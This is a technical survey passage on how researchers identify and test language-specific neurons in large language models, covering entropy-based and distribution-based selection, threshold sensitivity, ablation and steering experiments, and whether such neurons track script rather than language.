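The average damage is 1.20 for DLN and 0.57 for LAPE. DLN also uses fewer neurons, so its damage per neuron is a little over three times as high here. Across two models and two collections of text, the researchers report an advantage of up to 4.9 times. DLN's average damage to the other languages is only 0.006.

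The two methods mostly select different neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, both select 989 neurons, LAPE alone selects 3,598, and DLN alone selects 1,983, a Jaccard overlap of 0.15. The neurons that only LAPE selected did the least damage to the intended language (0.10, against 0.30 for those that only DLN selected) and the most to other languages.

Patching DLN's neurons also lowered accuracy in the intended language, by an average of 4.9 points on a reading comprehension test and 9.4 points on a school mathematics test. Patching LAPE's neurons lowered it by 2.8 and 7.0 points.

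Mean-patching favours DLN, however, because it moves each neuron across the same gap that DLN used to select it. Moving randomly chosen neurons in the same layers by the same number of standard deviations caused average damage of only 0.013, so the choice of neurons clearly matters. But most of DLN's advantage over LAPE disappears when the neurons are set to zero, as Tang and colleagues did. The average damage is then 0.37 for DLN and 0.41 for LAPE, though DLN is still about 1.4 times as damaging per neuron. The evidence for DLN is therefore stronger as a way to study what happens when neurons take on values typical of another language than as a way to find which neurons a language needs.

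In the table, DLN has only 27 Chinese neurons, and they do almost no damage, because DLN put 376 of its 403 Chinese-related neurons in multi-language clusters, most often with Japanese. Patching the neurons that Chinese and Japanese share raised the negative log probability of Chinese Wikipedia text by 1.24. Zeroing LAPE's Chinese neurons also damaged Japanese, whereas DLN's 27 had little effect on it, so a LAPE neuron labeled "Chinese" may well be a neuron for both languages. Chinese with Japanese was also the most common cluster in Aya-23-8B, a model trained specifically to be multilingual, followed by French with Spanish.

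DLN's results don't depend much on how one measures the difference between two histograms, provided the measure ignores the scale of the activations. When the researchers replaced the overlap coefficient with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the squared Hellinger distance or the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which also ignore scale, the resulting sets of neurons had Jaccard overlaps of 0.92 to 0.99 with the original. The Wasserstein distance and the energy distance, which depend on scale, gave overlaps of only 0.47 and 0.58, and the neurons they selected had less specific effects.

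The Wasserstein distance is the average distance that probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If all of a neuron's activations were ten times larger, its Wasserstein distances would be ten times larger, but its overlap coefficients would stay the same. Neurons with highly variable activations therefore tend to rank at the top by Wasserstein distance, whether or not they separate languages well.

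Comparing distributions doesn't solve the first problem, because each histogram still pools all the content in a language. In every form, neuron 1 is always at 1, and neurons 2 and 3 are at 0 half the time and at 2 the other half. Each neuron's overlap coefficients between forms are therefore all 1, so DLN would treat the three neurons as equally agnostic. To separate them, a method has to compare each neuron's responses to the same content in different forms.

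### Activations below zero

Treating a neuron as active only above zero comes from models that use ReLU, a nonlinearity that turns every negative input into zero, so a neuron with a negative input contributes nothing. SiLU and GELU, a similar smooth function, return small negative values instead. For example, SiLU turns −1 into −0.27 and −6 into −0.01. LAPE counts the neuron as inactive in both cases, although its output is close to zero only in the second.

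In a gated model, even a small negative gate value can have a large effect. With an input value of 10, a gate value of −0.27 gives an activation of −2.7. Gerstner and Schütze point out that a weakly negative gate also reverses the neuron's usual effect, so the neuron subtracts its output vector when the input pattern is present and adds it when the opposite pattern is present. They found clear cases of such neurons and conclude that one should not treat SiLU (which they call Swish) as essentially the same as ReLU.

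Ignoring values below zero seems to be why LAPE finds so little for English. About 70% of the English neurons that DLN found in Llama-3.1-8B have a negative average gate value on English text. Across all 188 neurons, the gate value averages 0.05 in English and 0.69 in the other languages. Setting these neurons to zero barely changes their values on English text and does damage of only 0.011. Setting them to their non-English average instead does damage of 1.466, which more than quadruples perplexity. The methods also differ in Llama-3.1-70B, where mean-patching the English neurons did damage of 1.49 with DLN and 0.23 with LAPE.

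"English neuron" is a slightly odd name for a neuron that is mostly inactive in English and active in the six other languages. The model can evidently predict English without these neurons, and activating them makes its English predictions much worse. It might be more natural to think of them as neurons for languages other than English.

A steering experiment supports this reading. The researchers tried to switch the model from English to another language by moving its English neurons to non-English values and the other language's neurons to their usual values. When they moved only the English neurons with negative averages, the output was in the intended language 75% of the time, compared with 15% for the positive ones and 1% for LAPE's English neurons. For switching into English, the positive neurons and LAPE's both worked about 96% of the time, and the negative ones worked 71% of the time.

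Negative values also seem to matter for grammar. *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong, Ning and colleagues, 2025) studies neurons whose pre-activations, the inputs to the nonlinearity, have a distribution far from a bell curve. These neurons tend to give very different values to similar inputs. The paper examines the ten pairs of tokens that one such neuron in Pythia 1.4B, a model that uses GELU, separated most relative to the similarity of their input vectors. The pairs consisted mostly of grammatical words, such as "for" and "the", and in eight of them both values were negative. A score based only on whether the neuron is above zero would count it as inactive on both tokens in those eight pairs.

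To test whether the model uses these differences, Kong and colleagues set negative pre-activations to zero in the most unusual neurons in each layer, in effect giving them a ReLU. Doing this to 2% of neurons doubled the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and doing it to 5% doubled the perplexity of Qwen3 8B. Changing random neurons in the same way had a much smaller effect.

They also ran a control to separate damage to grammar from general damage. Changing 1% of neurons, chosen for their unusual distributions, raised perplexity about as much as changing 20% to 50% of the most ordinary ones. But only changing the unusual 1% made the models much worse at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In Llama, the additional prediction errors were mostly on determiners, auxiliary verbs, particles and punctuation.

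The pattern was weaker in Llama than in Pythia, since most of the pairs Llama's neurons separated had one positive and one negative value. Even so, the intervention damaged grammar more in the Llama layers with more pairs of negative values. These tests show that models use the negative range, but because they all used English, they don't show that neurons use it to distinguish prose from code or notation.

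## How much depends on the threshold?

Neurons' entropy scores range continuously from near zero to near the maximum, with many in between, so the number of "language-specific" or "format-agnostic" neurons in a model depends on the cutoff researchers choose. Most set it at a percentile, such as the lowest 1% of scores, which fixes the number in advance.

### LAPE's two cut-offs

Tang and colleagues use an entropy cut-off, which selects the 1% of neurons with the lowest LAPE, and an activity cut-off, which is the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities in the model. In LLaMA-2 70B the activity cut-off is 0.515, so a neuron has to be active on more than half of the tokens in at least one language.

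The activity cut-off excludes neurons that almost never fire. A neuron active on only three tokens out of 700 million has an effective number of languages of at most three, and if all three tokens are French, its LAPE is zero. Gurgurov, Bäumel and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models*, describe such neurons as getting low entropy "trivially".

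The same cut-off also removes neurons that fire rarely because they respond only to particular words or constructions. For example, a neuron active only on French past-tense endings might fire on 4% of French tokens and on nothing else. LAPE would discard it, even though it would be perfectly specific to French. The method finds neurons that are active through most of the text in a language.

The activity cut-off also determines which languages a neuron belongs to. A selected neuron counts as specific to every language in which it exceeds the cut-off. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that a neuron shared by several languages is therefore still "language-specific" if its entropy is low enough. In LLaMA-2 70B, the counts for the seven languages add up to 34,527, but only about 23,000 neurons were selected, so the average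 selected neuron belongs to about 1.5 languages.

The rule sets the figure of 23,000, which is 1% of the model's 2.29 million neurons. Likewise, *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* reports that LAPE selects 4,587 neurons in both Llama-3.1-8B and Aya-23-8B. The total therefore can't show whether Aya's multilingual training affected how specialised its neurons are. Only the distribution of the selected neurons across languages and layers can vary.

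"The lowest 1%" is also less strict than it sounds, because LAPE ranks only the neurons that pass the activity cut-off. The cut-off must come first, since 4,587 is 1% of all the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B and a later cut-off would have removed some of them. Each neuron has seven activation probabilities, one per language, and passes if at least one exceeds the 95th percentile. 5% of the probabilities do, an average of 0.35 per neuron. The share of neurons that pass is therefore between 5%, if each passing neuron exceeds the percentile in all seven languages, and 35%, if each exceeds it in only one. This makes LAPE's lowest 1% somewhere between the lowest 3% and the lowest 20% of eligible neurons.

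### Settings in later studies

Later studies mostly keep the 95th percentile for activity and differ in the entropy cut-off. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) uses 1%. *Language Arithmetics* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) tries every whole percentage from 1% to 5%. Gurgurov, Bäumel and colleagues (2026), who use LAPE to choose which weights to fine-tune, use 5%.

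Even the same percentile can correspond to different activation probabilities in different models. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* applied LAPE to text in eleven programming languages and English, and the 95th percentile was 0.531 in CodeLlama 7B and 0.554 in Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose model. A neuron active on 54% of Python tokens, and less often on everything else, would be eligible in CodeLlama but not in Llama 3.1.

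That study calls LAPE "highly dependent on hyperparameter thresholds". It replaces the entropy percentile with an equal number of neurons per language, about 400 at the default settings. This makes it fairer to compare the effects of ablating different languages' neurons, but the counts can no longer show whether one programming language has more specific neurons than another.

### Moving the cut-off

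Tang and colleagues tested how much their choice of 1% mattered by varying the threshold from 0 to 10% in LLaMA-2 70B and ablating the neurons assigned to French. Perplexity rose markedly in French but little in most other languages, with Spanish the exception. They attribute this to the similarity of the two languages, and the assignment rule probably contributes, because it assigns some neurons to both. They report similar results for the other languages. The effect on French therefore doesn't require a cut-off of exactly 1%, but the test gives no reason to prefer 1%. At 10%, if the activity cut-off stayed the same, at least 29% of all eligible neurons would count as "language-specific".

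Comparisons between languages can be more fragile. Gurgurov and colleagues list the number of neurons that LAPE assigns to each of 21 languages in Llama-3.1-8B:

| Language | Lowest 1% | Lowest 3% | Lowest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61 | 116 | 151 |
| French | 269 | 988 | 1,786 |
| Danish | 431 | 1,771 | 3,344 |
| Maltese | 617 | 2,687 | 5,043 |
| Korean | 556 | 1,054 | 1,484 |
| Chinese | 681 | 1,564 | 2,286 |

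Korean has more specialised neurons than Danish at the 1% threshold but fewer than half as many at 5%. The study finds that languages in non-Latin scripts have more specialised neurons than languages in the Latin script. This holds at 1%, where they average 706 against 367, but at 5% the averages are nearly equal, at 2,629 and 2,604. This may be because non-Latin-script languages have more neurons with extremely low entropy but no more with moderately low entropy. That difference would still be interesting, but narrower than the 1% counts suggest.

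The additional neurons do have some effect on the model. Gurgurov and colleagues tried to make it answer simple questions in a different language by switching off the neurons for the question's language and boosting those for the intended one. This worked 42.3% of the time with the lowest 1% of neurons and 55.4% with the lowest 5%. Most of the gain came from the first increases in the threshold, and going from 4% to 5% added only 0.7 points.

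Sweeping the threshold can also show that a conclusion holds even though the size of the effect changes. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much each neuron contributes to 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. It then measured the Jaccard overlap between the most important neurons for different tasks, averaged over six models.

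| Neurons selected per task | Overlap within a domain | Overlap across domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 |
| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 |
| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 |

The difference between the two kinds of overlap was statistically significant at every cut-off, but the sets of neurons look nearly separate in the first row and largely shared in the last. Han and colleagues found the same trend when they ablated the neurons in one model. Damage within a domain was 12.9 times the damage to other domains at the strictest cut-off and 2.6 times at the loosest. In the distribution-overlap study, the neurons' effects likewise became less selective as the percentile cut-off was loosened.

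### The most agnostic tenth

Yuan and Su instead set a threshold for format-agnostic coordinates. They call a residual-stream coordinate format-agnostic if its format entropy exceeds the 90th percentile, and they report the share of such coordinates "per layer". This share peaks in the middle layers of all five models, at 19.5% in Qwen2.5-7B, 20.0% in GPT-2 XL, 20.8% in Mistral-7B, 21.1% in Llama-3.1-8B and 23.3% in Qwen2.5-3B.

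Their wording leaves open whether they calculated the percentile separately for each layer, but the results settle it. A separate cut-off for each layer would put 10% of coordinates above it in every layer, with no peak at all. They must have pooled the layers. Every layer of a model has the same number of coordinates, so if they pooled each model separately, the average over its layers is 10% by construction. (If they pooled all five models together, the 10% applies to the whole collection.)

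A peak of 21% therefore means that the layer has about twice its even share of the highest-entropy coordinates. It shows where those coordinates are concentrated, but not how many coordinates are format-agnostic in an absolute sense. If every coordinate in one model had an effective number of forms between 5.5 and 6.0, and every coordinate in another had between 1.2 and 2.5, both models would have exactly 10% "format-agnostic" coordinates, and both could have a peak of 21%. For the same reason, the higher peak in Qwen2.5-3B is not evidence that it has more format-agnostic coordinates than Qwen2.5-7B.

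Yuan and Su describe format-specific units as dominating the early and late layers, but they count only the top tenth of coordinates. The other 90% are not necessarily format-specific, since a coordinate just below the cut-off might have an effective number of 5.9. To count format-specific coordinates, they would need a second cut-off at the low end.

This also limits the comparison with Tang and colleagues, who count only the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. In LLaMA-2 70B, layers 5 to 47 each have only about 100 language-specific neurons out of more than 28,000. The rest could have entropies anywhere above the cut-off. A layer could have unusually few very specific neurons without having unusually many very agnostic ones, and vice versa.

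An absolute cut-off would avoid some of these problems. For example, a coordinate could be called format-agnostic if its effective number is at least 5 out of 6 (an entropy of 1.61). The choice of 5 would still be arbitrary, but the number of format-agnostic coordinates could then differ between models, and readers would know what it meant.

### What would anchor a cut-off?

A percentile rule always selects something, even from random numbers. One remedy is a reference distribution, which shows what scores would look like if form made no difference. For Yuan and Su's data, a researcher could take each group of six texts with the same content, shuffle their form labels, and recalculate the entropy of every coordinate. After $B$ shuffles, the p-value for a coordinate is

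$$p = \frac{1 + b}{B + 1}$$

where $b$ is the number of shuffles that gave an entropy at least as low as the real one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends tests of this kind for interpretability methods in general. It also suggests comparing a trained model with one whose weights are random. That would answer a different question, since an untrained network may well respond differently to Python and French simply because the tokens are different.

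A reference distribution can greatly change how a number should be read, as an example from another field shows. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found that on 20.2% of the questions in a test for models that take images and text, the models gained nothing from seeing the image. Shuffling the scores from the runs without images across questions still gave 17.0%, so only 3.2 points exceeded what chance pairing would produce.

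Yuan and Su used 1,000 shuffles in another analysis, which compares distances between whole activation vectors, but they describe no such test for their entropy scores. A shuffle test could also identify only format-specific coordinates. A coordinate whose score is consistent with chance may still be format-specific, because the sample may have been too small to detect a difference between formats. Showing that a coordinate is format-agnostic would require setting an absolute limit, such as 5 effective forms, and checking that its entropy stays above that limit when the texts are resampled.

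The number of tests matters too. Llama-3.1-8B has 131,072 residual-stream coordinates across its layers. If none of them had a preference for a form, about 6,550 would still pass a test at the 5% level. One solution is to compare the most extreme real score with the most extreme score from each shuffle. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) did this for the difference in a feature's average activation between two conditions. The largest real difference was 31.55. The largest difference in each of 200 shuffles averaged 1.43, and none reached 31.55. The equivalent for format entropy would be to record the lowest entropy in the whole model after each shuffle.

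Larger samples allow a unit to be placed more precisely relative to any cut-off. Tang and colleagues used 100 million tokens per language. If tokens were independent, the standard error of an activation probability near 0.5 would be about 0.00005. They aren't independent, so the real error is larger, but probably still small. The same calculation gives 0.0016 for the 100,000 tokens per language in the distribution-overlap study, and 0.07 for 54 texts.

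Yuan and Su average activation sizes instead, and the consequences depend on which version of their score they used. If a coordinate's activations follow the same bell curve around zero in every form, each average of 54 absolute values would typically be off by about 10%, which lowers the entropy by only 0.004 on average. Coordinates with no preference for any form would therefore score just below the maximum of 1.79, and chance would partly determine which of them ranked in the top tenth. The printed formula, which removes signs only after averaging, would give the same coordinate an entropy of about 1.55 on average, or 4.7 effective forms. The 54 texts are also less varied than their number suggests, because they consist of 18 concepts with three examples each.

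A researcher could check this by calculating the entropies on nine of the concepts, repeating the calculation on the other nine, and seeing whether the same coordinates reach the top tenth. Two random tenths would have a Jaccard overlap of about 5%. A high overlap would rule out sampling noise as the main explanation, but not a consistent flaw in the texts, such as prose always ending in a full stop.

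Causal tests are the most direct way to set the threshold, provided they use text that wasn't used to select the neurons. Tang and colleagues measured perplexity on a separate million tokens per language and included randomly chosen neurons for comparison. With such a test, one can add neurons in order of entropy until the next group harms other languages as much as the intended one. In CodeLlama 7B, ablating more than 12,500 neurons, about 3.5% of the total, sometimes harmed other languages more than the targeted language. Yuan and Su intervened on whole activation vectors and on a small subspace, but not on the coordinates above their entropy cut-off, so it is unknown whether those coordinates have any special role in the model.

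## Do language-specific neurons control a model's language?

Activation statistics can't show whether a model depends on a neuron, so Tang and colleagues also ablated the neurons that LAPE selected. They set one language's neurons to zero and measured how well the model then handled each language. They tested LLaMA-2, trained mostly on English text, and BLOOM, whose training text is divided more evenly among languages, and repeated the experiment with several other models, including Mistral and Phi-2.

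### Where the neurons are

In LLaMA-2 70B, English has 836 language-specific neurons, while each of the other six languages has between 4,980 (Vietnamese) and 6,154 (Spanish). Tang and colleagues suggest that English needs fewer because it dominates the training text. The method probably also lowers the English count, since LAPE does not detect neurons that are mostly inactive in English and active in every other language.

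The language-specific neurons cluster in the model's first and last layers. The second layer has about 7,000, most of the middle layers have about 100 each, and each of the last four has more than 1,000. Tang and colleagues compared these counts with the similarity between the model's internal vectors for translations of the same text. The similarity rises quickly in the first layers, peaks, and then falls, roughly the reverse of the neuron counts. They infer that the first layers convert each language into a shared representation and the last layers convert that representation back into the words of a particular language.

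Newer models lack the early cluster. In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov and colleagues found that most language-specific neurons in Llama-3.1-8B are in layers 17 to 28, with few in the first half of the model, and that Mistral-Nemo and Aya-Expanse have a similar distribution. The early layers of these models may still do some conversion. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* reports that most of the neurons that move a representation into the shared space are not language-specific, while most of those that move it out again are. LAPE would miss much of the input-side conversion if several languages used the same neurons for it.

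### Removing the neurons

Tang and colleagues ablated each language's neurons and measured perplexity across languages. The large increases were mostly in the language whose neurons were removed. For example, removing the French neurons mainly damaged French. Results for the other models were similar. Selecting neurons by average activation (LAVE) caused more interference between languages, and random selection gave no clear pattern. The main exception for LAPE is that removing either the Chinese or the Japanese neurons also damages the other language. About 25% of the two languages' neurons are the same.

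They also had LLaMA-2 70B answer open-ended questions, and GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 10:

| Language | No ablation | Random neurons | Its own neurons | Most damaging other set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 4.30 | 4.18 | 2.46 | 3.21 (Japanese) |
| French | 4.19 | 4.22 | 2.50 | 2.57 (Spanish) |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 3.35 | 2.01 | 2.29 (French) |
| Vietnamese | 3.70 | 3.53 | 2.74 | 3.01 (French) |
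| Indonesian | 4.16 | 4.42 | 2.84 | 3.34 (Spanish) |
| Japanese | 2.86 | 2.99 | 1.84 | 2.31 (Chinese) |

Each language's rating falls most when its own neurons are ablated, and ablating random neurons changes almost nothing. But the separation is much weaker than in the perplexity grid. A language's rating falls by 1.39 on average when its own neurons are ablated and by 0.63 when another language's are. Ablating the Vietnamese neurons even lowers the French and Spanish ratings (by 1.00 and 1.02) slightly more than the Vietnamese rating (by 0.96). Perhaps the separation is weaker because small errors build up when a model writes a whole answer, whereas perplexity measures each prediction on text the model didn't write.

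In one of their examples, a model with its Simplified Chinese neurons set to zero was asked about reaching the summit of Everest and answered in a mixture of Traditional Chinese and English. The answer still described an excited climber at the summit, which suggests that the model could still process the question's meaning but could not keep to one way of writing.

### Understanding and producing a language

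If these neurons matter mainly for writing, ablating them should do less damage on tests that require little writing. Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, tested this with multiple-choice questions on LLaMA-2 7B. Zeroing LAPE's neurons left English accuracy at 45.8%, lowered Chinese accuracy from 34.7% to 34.1%, and raised Vietnamese accuracy from 37.2% to 38.3%. Zeroing the same number of random neurons resulted in lower accuracy than zeroing LAPE's in all three languages.

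Le and Li argue that LAPE finds neurons that activate mainly for one language, which may not be the neurons the model needs to process that language. Their own method traces each prediction back through the network and scores how much each neuron contributed to it. Zeroing the Vietnamese neurons it selected cut Vietnamese accuracy to 22.3%, about the level of guessing among four options. English accuracy also fell by 10.6 points and Chinese by 6.5, and zeroing the Chinese neurons lowered English and Vietnamese accuracy more than Chinese. These neurons therefore affect accuracy on such tests more than LAPE's do, but they are less specific to one language.

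Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, found something similar in Llama 3.1 8B. Setting the neurons LAPE identified to zero clearly raised perplexity, but accuracy on XNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, fell by only 0.6 to 1.5 points in Vietnamese, Hindi and Urdu. They conclude that setting a neuron to zero may not be a good way to deactivate it.

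Their question-answering results point to a different explanation. Zeroing does seem to disable the neurons, but a model can choose one of three labels without them. XQuAD requires the exact words of an answer from a passage, and zeroing LAPE's neurons lowered the share of exact matches from 41% to 32% in Vietnamese, from 38% to 23% in Hindi and from 56% to 33% in Chinese. The losses in Mistral Nemo were even larger.

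Understanding and writing are not fully separate, though, at least for neurons selected in other ways. Zeroing the Vietnamese neurons that Le and Li selected lowered accuracy by almost 15 points on a Vietnamese reading test that requires almost no writing.

### Steering the output language

LLaMA-2 often replies in English to a question in another language. Tang and colleagues tried to correct this by raising the activations of the neurons for the question's language to their average in that language. The share of answers in the right language rose from 40% to 99% for Indonesian, from 60% to 97% for Vietnamese and from 73% to 90% for French. The quality ratings changed little, rising by up to 0.51 in five languages and falling by 0.13 in Vietnamese. The researchers also zeroed the Spanish neurons and activated the Chinese ones for a Spanish question, and got a fluent Chinese answer, although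 its first word was the English "Time".

Gurgurov and colleagues attempted such switches using six short questions like "Where are you from?". Their most successful method, adding a neuron's average activation to its current value, worked 55.4% of the time. Replacing the value worked 42.8% of the time. They suggest that addition preserves more of what the neuron was already doing. When they did not change the neurons for the question's language, addition worked only 43.3% of the time. Languages that are probably rare in the training text were the hardest to switch to.

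They also zeroed the neurons of several languages in turn while asking questions in English. Without its English neurons, Llama-3.1-8B sometimes answered in Spanish, French or Russian. As they zeroed the neurons of more European languages, the answers shifted towards Russian, Arabic and Chinese, and later Thai and Vietnamese. This looks like competition between languages, where weakening the strongest lets the next strongest take over. But some answers were still in English at the end, so the selected neurons can't be the only thing that makes the model write English.

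Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, report much higher success rates, above 90% on average for their best settings. They gave the model incomplete facts, such as "Dublin is the capital city of", and set the target language's neurons to high values typical of that language. Their score is the share of facts for which the answer in the target language became more probable relative to the answer in the original language. Any increase counts, so a score of 90% doesn't mean that the model switched languages 90% of the time.

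Their control results show another problem with the score. When they set the English neurons to zero, which should suppress English, 84% to 100% of answers to Indonesian prompts still shifted towards English. A high score for English is therefore weak evidence that amplifying English neurons has a specific effect. The score is more informative for Russian, where amplification scored 100% in all three models and zeroing scored only 3% to 19%.

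### Neurons are not the only way to steer

*CLaS-Bench* (2026) compares ways of making a model answer in a given language, using 70 questions in each of 32 languages. Its score is the harmonic mean of the share of answers in the right language and the relevance of the answers, so a method must do well on both to score well. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, intervening on LAPE's neurons averaged 80.1 out of 100, while telling the model in English which language to use averaged 67.7.

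The best method, which scores 84.5, subtracts the average residual-stream vector for the original language from the average for the target language and adds the difference to the residual stream, without selecting any neurons. This method and LAPE are about equal for many languages, but LAPE's neurons do much worse for Danish (53.7 against 90.1) and slightly better for Hindi (93.2 against 90.5). For some languages, such as Georgian and Swahili, a plain instruction beats both.

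*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) likewise changed the output language with directions in activation space. It found these directions with principal component analysis, which identifies the directions along which data vary most, and tested them in seven models using about 1.32 million generated texts. Steering too strongly, or in the wrong layers, changed the meaning of the output as well as its language.

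Neuron steering and vector steering are more alike than they look. If a researcher adds a boost $b_i$ to every neuron in a set $S$ of a plain MLP, and $v_i$ is each neuron's output vector, the total change to the block's output is

$$\Delta = \sum_{i \in S} b_i v_i$$

which is one fixed vector, the same at every token. In a gated MLP, adding $b_i$ to the gate value gives $\sum_{i \in S} b_i (x \cdot k_i) v_i$ instead, where $k_i$ is the neuron's input pattern, so the change also depends on the token. In both cases the later layers receive only the sum. The sum could point towards Chinese even if few of the individual output vectors do.

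### Do the neurons help with tasks?

A model fine-tuned on a task in English can often do the task in other languages, an ability called cross-lingual transfer. Mondal and colleagues tested whether activating the neurons for the other language improves this transfer. On XNLI, setting LAPE's neurons to their averages changed Llama's accuracy by between −1.0 and +0.4 points. Fine-tuning the neurons didn't help either, and gave about the same results as fine-tuning random ones.

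Gurgurov and colleagues are more optimistic, reporting improvements of up to 10–20% on some combinations of task and language and little change on most others. They credit adding to neurons' activations instead of replacing them, using a wider range of languages, and using models without task-specific fine-tuning. But results in Hindi and Urdu improved when the researchers activated almost any language's neurons, so at least some of the gains may have little to do with the language those neurons are assigned to.

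Rahmanisa and colleagues report averages closer to Mondal's. Across six models and three tests of knowledge and reasoning, amplifying a language's own neurons changed average accuracy by −0.8 to +1.3 points. Amplifying another language's neurons lowered accuracy on one of the reasoning tests by 3.4 to 7.2 points.

Training the neurons on more text in the language has worked better. In their 2026 study, Gurgurov and colleagues fine-tuned only the weights of the neurons LAPE identified, 0.2% to 1% of the model, on up to 100 million tokens in each of 12 underrepresented languages, including Maltese, Welsh and Nepali. Llama-3.1-8B's average score on tests in these languages rose from 29.6 to 33.0. Training the same number of random neurons raised it only to 29.9, and training the whole model lowered it to 11.9.

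The separate tests show where the advantage over random neurons comes from:

| Test | Before training | Language neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into the language | 11.6 | 16.6 | 15.8 |
| Translation into English | 28.8 | 31.4 | 31.0 |
| Reading comprehension | 66.5 | 66.8 | 59.8 |
| Topic classification | 40.9 | 44.9 | 34.1 |
| General ability (six tests) | 63.1 | 63.0 | 58.8 |

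On FLORES, one of two collections in the study, training random neurons teaches the model to translate almost as well as training language neurons does. But it also damages the model's other abilities, which training language neurons mostly leaves intact. The study calculated LAPE over the 12 target languages only, so a neuron specific to Maltese among those 12 could still be very active in English. Inactivity in English therefore may not explain why training the language neurons does less damage.

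In the later layers, the training also changed the neurons' output vectors three to five times as much as their gate and input patterns. Learning a language in this way seems to depend more on changing what the neurons add to the residual stream than on changing what activates them.

### Neurons that every language needs

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, looked for units that languages share. They use "neuron" for any row or column of a model's weight matrices, which is broader than an element of the MLP's wide vector. They count a unit as related to a language if removing it changes the model's output vector by more than a threshold on every sentence in a sample of that language. "Shared" units are related to all six languages they tested: English, Chinese, Thai, French, German and Swahili. They call a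 language's remaining units "exclusive", which is misleading because a unit related to five of the six languages would still count.

Across 20 models, shared and exclusive units each make up very roughly 0.3% of the total. Deactivating the shared units raised perplexity in every language, while deactivating the same number of random units had little effect. In older models such as Qwen1.5, the shared and exclusive units were about equally important, but in Qwen2.5, removing the shared units increased perplexity by several orders of magnitude more. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that newer models have developed a form of abstract thought that doesn't depend on any language.

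The results are consistent with that, but they don't show it. The method selects shared units because removing them changes the output in all six languages, so we should expect removing them together to damage all six. And a unit can be essential in every language without representing any content. Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026), who developed a method for changing a model's default language, warn that corrupting a few outlier weights can destroy a model's behaviour altogether. Chen's method could easily select units of this kind.

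Perplexity also exaggerates differences between badly damaged models because it is the exponential of the average negative log probability. If one ablation raises that average by 2 and another raises it by 9, the first multiplies perplexity by about 7 and the second by about 8,100. A perplexity difference of "several orders of magnitude" could therefore reflect a much smaller difference in prediction error.

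Chen and colleagues also trained each kind of unit on general text. In Llama-3.2-3B, training the shared units raised average accuracy on school mathematics in five languages by 5.7 points, compared with 3.6 for the exclusive units and 0.7 for random ones. This is better evidence that the shared units do something useful for reasoning across languages. But to show that a unit is form-invariant, a researcher would have to check that it responds the same way to the same problem in each language.

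### From sets to single neurons

The ablation and steering experiments provide good evidence that certain sets of neurons influence which language a model writes, but much less evidence about the individual neurons in those sets. Ablating 5,000 Chinese neurons would have the same effect whether each contributed a little or a few hundred were responsible for all of it. In the comparison with the distribution-based method, most of the neurons that LAPE selected in Llama-3.1-8B did little damage when ablated. Many neurons may therefore be "Chinese" or "French" by their activation statistics but have little effect on the model's Chinese or French.

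The label also doesn't specify what activates a neuron. A French neuron might respond to articles, accented letters, or a verb ending. It might even respond to a topic, because Tang and colleagues used Wikipedia articles that are not translations of one another, and the French ones presumably mention France more often. Saha and colleagues similarly argue that editing single neurons is unreliable because one neuron can carry information about language, topic and style at once.

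When Mondal and colleagues fixed LAPE's Chinese neurons in Llama 3.1 at their average activation on Chinese text, exact matches on Chinese question answering fell from 56% to 10%. A more lenient score that credits partly correct answers fell from 77.5 to 62.8, so many of the answers were still close. If these neurons only indicated that a text was Chinese, their activations would be about the same throughout any Chinese text, and fixing them would change very little. The model evidently uses their variation within Chinese text. The same intervention barely changed the results in Vietnamese and Hindi, where the neurons could be closer to simple indicators of the language.

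## Do language-specific neurons follow the language or its script?

A neuron that is active mainly on Hindi text may be responding to the Hindi language or to Devanagari, the script usually used to write it. Comparing languages can't easily separate the two, because related languages often share a script. Gurgurov and colleagues found that Swedish and Danish share 290 LAPE neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, about three quarters of each language's set, but the two languages have similar alphabets as well as similar words. Rahmanisa and colleagues found overlaps between Indonesian and Malay, which are closely related, and between Chinese and Japanese, which share characters.

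A cleaner test keeps the sentences the same and changes only the script. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* and concluded that language-specific neurons mainly encode script.

### The romanisation experiment

Verma and colleagues took text in eleven languages from FLORES+, a collection of sentences translated into many languages. Nine of the eleven use a non-Latin script. They converted the text to Latin letters with a standard transliteration program, which gave them versions in the native script, in Latin letters with diacritics (accents and similar marks), and in Latin letters without them. For example, the Hindi word हिन्दी becomes "hindī" and then "hindi". The conversion keeps the words and their order but can lose information, since romanised Chinese without tone marks spells many different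 words alike.

They then applied LAPE separately to each version in four models: Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They also applied it to SAE features, keeping only those active in at least 98% of texts and on at least 10% of tokens in some language. They measured the Jaccard overlap between the sets LAPE selected for each version.

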